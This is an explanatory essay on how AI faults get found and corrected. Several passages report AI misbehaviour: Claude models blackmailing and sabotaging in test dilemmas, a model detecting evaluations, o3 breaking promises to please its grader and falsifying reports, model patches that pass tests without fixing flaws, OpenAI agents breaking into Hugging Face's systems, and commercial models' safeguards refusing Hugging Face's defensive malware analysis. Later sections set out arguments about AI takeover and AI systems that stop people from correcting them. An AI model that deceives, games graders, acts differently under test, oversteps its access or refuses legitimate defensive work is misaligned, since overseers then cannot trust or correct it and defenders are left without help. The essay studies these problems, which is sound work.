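In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers who were about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The test gave the model chances to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

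| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

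The first attempt used about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, but it achieved little. Adding reasons worked much better. The advice examples worked best for their size, although they looked least like the test. In these, the model only advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and it bases its careful answer on Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

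The researchers also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best overall. The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's products. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

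Kutasov and colleagues think the fault arose because Claude's safety training consisted mostly of chat conversations and hardly covered agents that use tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Examples of good behaviour in one kind of dilemma fill only a small part of that gap. The reasons for good behaviour can also apply to cases that nobody thought to include. A trainee pharmacist who understands why concentration matters will check the strength of a new syrup, while one who has memorised a rule about fever syrup may not.

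Another experiment offers some support for this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. But the researchers say they do not fully understand why their methods work. Adding reasons is also not enough if the reasons are poor. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better.

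Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the May study shows that some training carries over and Lindsey was describing what often happens. Anthropic can sometimes make fixes that work beyond the test, but not yet reliably.

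### Models that know what earns a good score

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's researchers then tried to suppress this awareness by altering the model's internal activity during a pre-release audit.

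Training may encourage models to aim for high scores. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

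*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task.

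| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version therefore sided with the grader much more. The gap also widened in a test where the model could falsify a report, and on average across 14 programming tests that measured only harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and left out the grader, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

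The study covers a single training run, mostly short programming tasks, and versions of o3 without safety training, so models on sale may behave differently. But it is a serious warning about fixes that companies judge by scores. Anyone who saw only the 9% figure would think the later version was more honest. If safety training mainly teaches a model what graders look for, its score will improve while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

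Passing a test may be only weak evidence that a fix is real. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that they have removed a fault. If a real fix always passes the test and a superficial one passes 90% of the time, passing raises the chance that the fix is real only to 53%. If a real fix also always passes a separate audit, but a superficial one passes just 20% of the time, passing the audit instead raises the chance to 83%. But if the model detects audits and behaves well during them, passing the audit is almost as weak evidence as passing the test.

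Companies can avoid this difficulty by returning to an earlier version without the fault, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but only if such a version exists. *AI Safety at the Frontier* adds that training on cases similar to a test makes the test less reliable, so companies should keep some tests out of training.

### More flaws than people can repair

A reliable fix helps only once somebody makes and installs it. This has become a problem in computer security, because AI now finds software flaws faster than people repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to its strongest models to search for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers and publishes a ledger of the findings.

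By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger of these flaws and found only 217 marked as fixed (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

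Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives a more favorable figure than VulnCheck's, with 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Glasswing* that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the number of repairs, but even by that count nearly nine in ten reported flaws remain open.

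Maintainers have been fixing flaws faster since the spring, but not fast enough to keep up with new reports. By 22 May, they had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to figures from Anthropic's dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). By November, the share fixed had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. On average, maintainers received 21 new reports a day and released about three fixes.

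Much of the delay comes from checking whether a reported flaw is real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94%. But most of the reports that reached maintainers, 3,225 of the 5,087, had not gone through this check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had to sort through such reports. Of 34 published reports about curl, the project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, had confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine.

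Claude also exaggerates how serious the flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same set. Anthropic also acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reports duplicated its other findings.

Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. Cornelißen runs a small project that uses AI to look for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That rate is much higher than Glasswing's, but he is describing his own project, and careful checking limits how many flaws it can report.

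Companies with large paid staffs can repair far more. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. But many companies depend on open-source software that they do not pay anyone to maintain.

Attackers use only a small share of flaws, so the backlog is less dangerous than it looks. VulnCheck puts that share at about 1.4% for all software, and found that attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, though they have had less time to use the newest flaws. But VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by 9 November, about twice the total for 2025. If the share stays at 1.4%, the number that attackers use will roughly double, to about 1,300, and maintainers cannot know which flaws those will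 be.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 software developers repaired a dangerous flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, before attackers could use it widely. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that security researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them. An attacker could run programs on a website's server without logging in, and so steal data or change the site.

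The tools for exploiting the bugs had changed since 2024, though the bugs themselves had not. A decision not to fix a bug can therefore become outdated, just as a fix can.

Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language. Over several months, they arranged to get fixes to the biggest hosting companies before publishing them on 21 October. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to attack before the fixes came out. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites, and TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis* also lists the Internet Archive among those affected. According to Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Amazon later identified an attempted attack from 17 October, four days before the public fix.

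The feared wave of attacks did not come. Whittaker gives much of the credit to the people who kept the details secret, but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Website owners briefly stopped normal use while they installed the fix. This was a nuisance for readers, but a small one compared with the benefit of protecting so many servers.

At the end of October, millions of websites and servers had still not installed the fix. It has to be installed separately on every server, and nobody can make all the owners do so. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* a further flaw that would not get an emergency fix. The PHP Foundation says it is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors.

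### Can AI speed up the repairs?

People who favour continued development can reply that better AI will help clear the backlog that AI has created. In the PHP case, AI helped defenders work out that known bugs were dangerous, which attackers might otherwise have discovered first. Models have also quickly become better at finding new flaws. On one academic test, they found under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic's service also sends maintainers proposed fixes with its reports (Gooding, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, 2026).

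AI has been less reliable at repairing flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to repair six serious flaws that people had already fixed. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few repairs succeeded. Some repairs passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Anthropic had the same problem when it trained Claude on dilemmas like those in its test.

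The researchers chose flaws that needed complicated repairs, so AI may do much better on simple ones. They also used ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may do better. They still think AI can help with repairs if skilled engineers supervise it closely.

AI has already helped with safety research. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude drafted the advice examples, and misbehaviour was 19% without its rewriting step and about 1% with it. People chose the experiments and judged the results, but they could not have written millions of words of training text nearly as fast as Claude did. However, an AI researcher that works for a good score may produce safety fixes that also score well but do not last. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to work for scores to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

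Even reliable AI would shorten only some of the steps in fixing a flaw. Suppose it takes two weeks to find the flaw, two to write a fix, three to check it and three to get it installed. If AI does the first two steps ten times faster, the total falls from ten weeks to 6.4. To save much more, people would have to let AI check and install fixes with less supervision, and the repairs that Mierczuk and colleagues examined were not good enough to justify that.

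## Do governments act on expert advice in time?

A government can order a company to fix a fault that the company would rather leave alone, but first it has to decide whether the evidence justifies an order. If it acts early, it may write a rule that achieves nothing, and rules are hard to remove once officials and companies have built their routines around them. If it waits for proof, the harm may spread. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out.

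That report has a smaller version of the same problem. Its first edition appeared in January 2025, and updates between editions began before the end of the year. A headline gave the reason: *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

### How much evidence is enough?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest AI models. He wanted an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other AI researchers made a more careful version of the argument. They wrote that policies that commit a government heavily should require a high standard of evidence of risk.

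In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from gathering that evidence. Companies hold much of it and don't always share it. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. A good safety record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

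Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. They point out that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The 17 listed such ties when they later published a revised version of their argument. Legislators should know about these ties when they consider a call for more evidence.

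Casper and colleagues propose separating rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is the second. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 policies of the second kind for AI, such as registering models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and the United States and Britain one each.

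Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers, because an opponent may use the document in court. A legal duty to keep records takes away that choice, so it could change what companies write down.

The two camps agree more than they appear to. Bommasani's group also wanted incident reporting and monitoring, though it gave regulators no definite role in them, and many supporters of evidence-based policy now want governments to encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers from lawsuits. They still disagree about whether to restrict a product before it has hurt anyone. As with minimum viable evidence, the right choice depends heavily on how bad the consequences of a mistaken rule would be.

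California ended up between the two positions. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harms. It appeared in June, and in September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The law followed the report very quickly, partly because a bill was already before the legislature and because disclosure costs companies much less than limits on their products would.

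### Do officials use the evidence they receive?

US federal agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments when they plan a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did. Universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least through public comments. Companies can still influence officials in meetings, or by funding the research that others cite.

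Government agencies may cite expert advice without following it. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies mention comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. The two-thirds figure is not a failure rate, since many comments deserve rejection. The study also covered all kinds of federal rules, not AI rules specifically.

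### The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023, while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the text. Parliament and the governments added duties for general-purpose models and agreed on the law in December 2023. It came into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates.

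| Duty or power | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
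| Same duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the postponements in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and national governments agreed on the new dates in May 2026.

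The duties on general-purpose models therefore became enforceable more than five years after the Commission's proposal and 44 months after ChatGPT's release. For hiring software, the wait from the proposal will be over six and a half years. Some of this delay was useful, because if lawmakers had finished in 18 months, they would have passed a law with no rules specific to chatbots.

The Act covers several steps of the correction loop. From December 2027 at the earliest, makers of high-risk systems will have to keep collecting data on how their systems perform after sale. They will also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if somebody has died. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", already have to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

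Serious harm to a person's health can count as a serious incident. If the dosing chatbot ran on one of these models, its maker might have to report an overdose that put a child in hospital, but the maker would first have to find out about it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order companies to fix or withdraw them, and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. By October critics were faulting the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter comes from the Future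 of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 open letter and wants strict enforcement.

### Has the scientific panel raised an alarm?

Under the AI Act, a panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, at least a simple majority must support the alert, and the experts have to give their reasons. Under Article 90 (ai-act-law.eu), the Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

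Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its own powers began. But it did not appoint the experts until 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*), so there was nobody to send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

No alert from the panel was publicly known by early December 2026. The panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel could have sent an unannounced alert, because Article 90 requires the Commission to inform a board of member states before it acts, but not the public. The Commission can also question a company without an alert. The panel would be most clearly useful if it noticed something the Commission's small staff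 had missed, and there is no public example of that yet.

### New York's law on hiring software

In November 2021 New York City passed one of the first laws on AI in hiring. Employers that use software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check every year whether it favours people of one sex or race. They must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The city postponed enforcement twice while it worked out the details, and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

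This rule is close to the sort that Casper and colleagues recommend, because its main purpose is to produce evidence, but it produced very little. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search, as a job applicant might, for the documents that 391 employers should have published. They found audit reports from 18 employers (less than 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

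Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers with no report had broken the law. The law covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report might not use such software, or it might have interpreted the law as not applying to it.

The city did not find out either, because the department in charge relied on complaints and received two in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, so complaints were unlikely to reveal much. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When they phoned the city's helpline with test complaints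 about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

Lawmakers could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such software. Failing to declare would then be a violation that anyone could spot.

A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. New York's law imposes duties on employers but not on the firms that make the software. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study a related case in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. One company makes a general-purpose model and a specialist firm adapts it, for example to screen job applicants. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

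Suppose that without any rule, the model's maker would bring the product to a safety level of 4 and the specialist would raise it to 8. A new law then requires the specialist to reach 7. Because the specialist must now reach 7 regardless, the maker can stop its safety work, saving the whole cost and losing only a little revenue. The product ends up at 7 instead of 8, so the law has made it less safe. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can avoid this and even leave both better off. Their result comes from a simple model and does not show that New York's law made any software worse. But it is a reason to doubt the common advice to regulate only the uses of AI and not the underlying models.

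### What have companies reported in California?

Under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how much companies have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office had released no count by early December 2026. It does not have to publish its first annual summary, which will leave out the companies' names, until 1 January 2027.

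The count may be very low, because the law defines incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that could kill dozens of people. The dosing chatbot's overdoses would not qualify. Even the July 2026 escape might not, since it injured nobody. It would probably count only under a clause about models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the clause applied. A low number in the first summary would therefore be weak evidence that little had gone wrong.

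Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York State and Illinois as a first step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. The plan was to require disclosure, wait for evidence and then write precise rules. Amodei now thinks the evidence has arrived and governments are at least a year behind it. He proposes compulsory outside tests of the largest models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. His proposal would let the government block a model that failed.

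A large company can afford such tests more easily than a small rival, so Anthropic has an interest here. Amodei's account also does not show that disclosure laws work as intended. The essay's main evidence, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, came from Anthropic's own discovery in its model and not from an incident report to California.

### Advice without binding power

Governments have plenty of expert advice on AI. In November 2026 the European Commission's ethics group added the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members summarise the evidence in annual reports that may be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The report by Bengio and colleagues also recommends no particular policy. Avoiding recommendations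 makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to accept the same facts, but it leaves the whole decision to governments.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He cannot make any country take part. A year would be very quick for a treaty, but AI can change a lot in that time.

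A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. G20 agreements are not legally binding. Burnham has far more power at home, where a government with a majority can usually pass a bill. But according to Business Quarter, he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. This order is defensible because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British law would cover only part of what they do. However, it also postpones the one binding measure that Britain could adopt on its own.

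According to Uuk, Finland, Norway and 20 other states have signed an initiative to create a standing international organisation to monitor AI safety, and the EU supports it. The United States opposes international regulation of AI. Monitoring would help detect harms, but it would not oblige anyone to act. The Montreal Protocol's scientific panels, by contrast, reported to a meeting that could tighten the limits for every member.

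### Rules that change with the evidence

Adaptive regulation is meant to avoid the evidence dilemma by making rules easier to correct. Lawmakers can set a review date, by which officials must examine whether the rule still works. They can add an expiry clause, which ends the rule unless they vote to renew it. Or they can let an agency change a number in the rule without a new law.

The AI Act does the last of these. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can change that figure. A change may be needed because developers have learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that thresholds based only on training may therefore work less well. California's legislature has kept more control. From 2027 a state department will review the definitions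 in SB 53 every year, but it can only recommend changes.

When a rule has an expiry clause, its supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to remove it. This makes outdated rules easier to drop, but it also means that a company that dislikes a good rule can hope for deadlock. Expiry clauses therefore suit rules that lawmakers adopted on weak evidence better than rules that protect people from a well-known danger.

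Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes reviews every three or six months, along with preset triggers that automatically tighten controls if a certain ability or pattern of incidents appears. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow 1.8-fold between quarterly reviews, 3.2-fold between half-yearly ones and tenfold between annual ones. The triggers could save more time than the reviews, because officials would have decided how to respond before the evidence arrived. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and officials would still have to choose triggers for dangers they may not foresee.

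Companies also adapt to rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that they will split up or relabel products to stay out of a high-risk category. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated a market of 80 companies that learn by trial and error which behaviour is most profitable, and copy profitable rivals. A simulated regulator limits risky conduct, and in some versions it also updates the limit when it sees harm or when many companies operate just inside it.

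| Type of rule | Share of companies just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 37% | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41% | 0.202 |
| Precise, with ordinary updates | 41% | 0.194 |
| Precise, with updates and protection against gaming | 38% | 0.177 |

Making the rule precise increased the harm, because companies knew exactly how much they could get away with. Ordinary updates reduced harm by only 4%, and companies stayed close to the limit each time it changed. The protected version did better with the same audit budget. It made audits less predictable and let the regulator step in when a company seemed to be causing harm, even if the company had followed the rule as written. Most of the improvement came from the power to step in, and harm rose to 0.197 when He removed it.

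These companies are simulated, and He chose the costs and harms that drive their behaviour. The simulation shows that gaming can defeat frequent updates, but not how often it does. The vague rule also did slightly better than the most elaborate one, though real companies would complain, with some justification, that they could not tell what it required.

For the dosing chatbot, the simulation suggests that a regulator should check that the chatbot asks about the syrup and also count overdoses. A company can pass the check with a question so easy to skip that most parents skip it. Overdose figures would be harder for the company to fake if the regulator got them from hospitals and poison-control centres.

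## Which harms cannot be corrected afterwards?

Some harms would last even if researchers, companies and governments all acted quickly. If the dosing chatbot kills a child, a later fix can't help that child, but it can still protect others. Correction fails more completely when there is no second chance, nobody can detect the harm, nobody can withdraw whatever is causing it, or the harm takes away people's power to act.

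### Failures that leave no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. They argue that developers would therefore get only one attempt. Engineers usually make things safe by studying how earlier versions failed, but nobody would be left to study this failure.

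Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* discusses harms that cannot be corrected at length, mostly through cases where capable people prepared well and still failed. In November 1982, after NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years, engineers sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The designers had expected that it might need repairs and had built it to accept updates by radio. But the new software accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact, so it could not correct the error. People would likewise be unable to correct an AI that could stop them from changing it.

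Many safety researchers reply that developers can practice on weaker AI systems. If failures get worse gradually, developers should see a bad one before a fatal one and can learn from it. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that people can avoid some of these final tests. If the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each AI system, no single system could take over even if it tried. Carlsmith expects other cases to be harder to avoid, such as a group of AI systems that could take over by cooperating.

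Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something from weaker systems. But he argues that people must be able to survive every experiment, so the AI being tested is always one that could not defeat them, and an AI that reasons well would know this. Similarly, lending somebody ten dollars does not show whether to trust them with a billion. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that even if progress is gradual, developers must at some point apply what they learned from failures they survived to a situation where they would not survive failure.

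A commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that the two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Both accept that there is a decisive test and that earlier experiments help. They disagree about how much of what is learned from those experiments carries over to the decisive test, and Yudkowsky's analogies cannot measure that.

Suppose that the first superintelligence would otherwise have ten fatal faults, and that practice on weaker systems has a 95% chance of removing each one. The chance of removing all ten is about 60%. It rises to 90% if the chance of removing each fault is 99%, and falls to 11% if it is 80%. These figures assume that one fault is enough for disaster. If a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails 20% of the time, all three fail less than 1% of the time. But the safeguards may not be independent, because a capable adversary looks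 for a weakness they share.

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three questions it leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Their argument therefore does not prove that a catastrophe is coming, but it is a good reason not to treat a long record of correcting small failures as evidence that people could correct a catastrophic one.

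### Faults that nobody sees

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth writes that people would probably survive advanced AI if they could handle it this way, so he looks for cases in which they cannot see what goes wrong.

One example is a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages. Developers can do this by fixing faults or, more easily, by switching off the messages. If they switch them off, the executive's figures improve but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on people's ratings has the same effect, because it removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they overlook.

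The flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings, only partly fits this account. The public noticed the flattery within days, so people could see the fault when they were not just rating one answer at a time.

Sometimes a danger goes unnoticed because nobody thinks to ask about it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works, and its owner publishes the plans without asking whether somebody could easily turn it into a bomb. More tests of how well it powers a house would not reveal the danger.

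An AI could suggest the missing question, but people might not be able to judge its advice. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy prepare gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, while another says it is part of a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right, and testing the powder would be dangerous.

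Companies have always hidden faults from their managers and customers, and Wentworth argues that humanity survived this only because it lacked the technology to wipe itself out by accident. This argument depends on future AI being far more dangerous than older products, which is the point in dispute. For harms short of extinction, leaded petrol shows that a hidden fault can last for decades.

Better measurement can reveal many hidden faults. Højmark and colleagues, for example, found a way to test whether o3 was trying to please its grader. A company could also plant known faults in copies of a model and count how many its testers find. If they find 18 out of 20, they probably miss about one in ten faults of that type. The company would learn little about types of fault nobody thought to plant.

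Researchers can also repeat a test on an AI model thousands of times in a day, which nobody could do with a child exposed to lead. This helps them find faults in the model, but it does not help much with slow effects on the people who use it, because those effects still take years to appear.

### Publishing a model's weights

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer replace every copy. Suppose a clinic's app runs a downloaded copy of the dosing chatbot. The company can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make the clinic install it and may not know the clinic exists.

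Most clinics would install the correction once they heard about it, because they do not want to harm children. Criminals who want a dangerous model will keep it and remove its safeguards. Publishing weights therefore makes misuse much harder to correct than ordinary faults.

Open release also helps people correct harms. Outsiders can study a published model without asking its maker for access, and they can keep testing the same version for years. People who have grown attached to a chatbot can keep it when the company retires it. Defenders can adapt a model for tasks that a company's own filters would block.

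In July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked work that involved malicious software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then turned to GLM, a Chinese model with published weights. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations that promised to share open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort by companies that fear limits on open models.

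Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has an interest here too. But its difficulty was real, and a filter that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers also causes harm. A company could partly solve this by giving approved defenders access to an unfiltered model on its servers, and it could withdraw that access later. But defenders would need approval before an attack, and would still depend on a company or government that might refuse.

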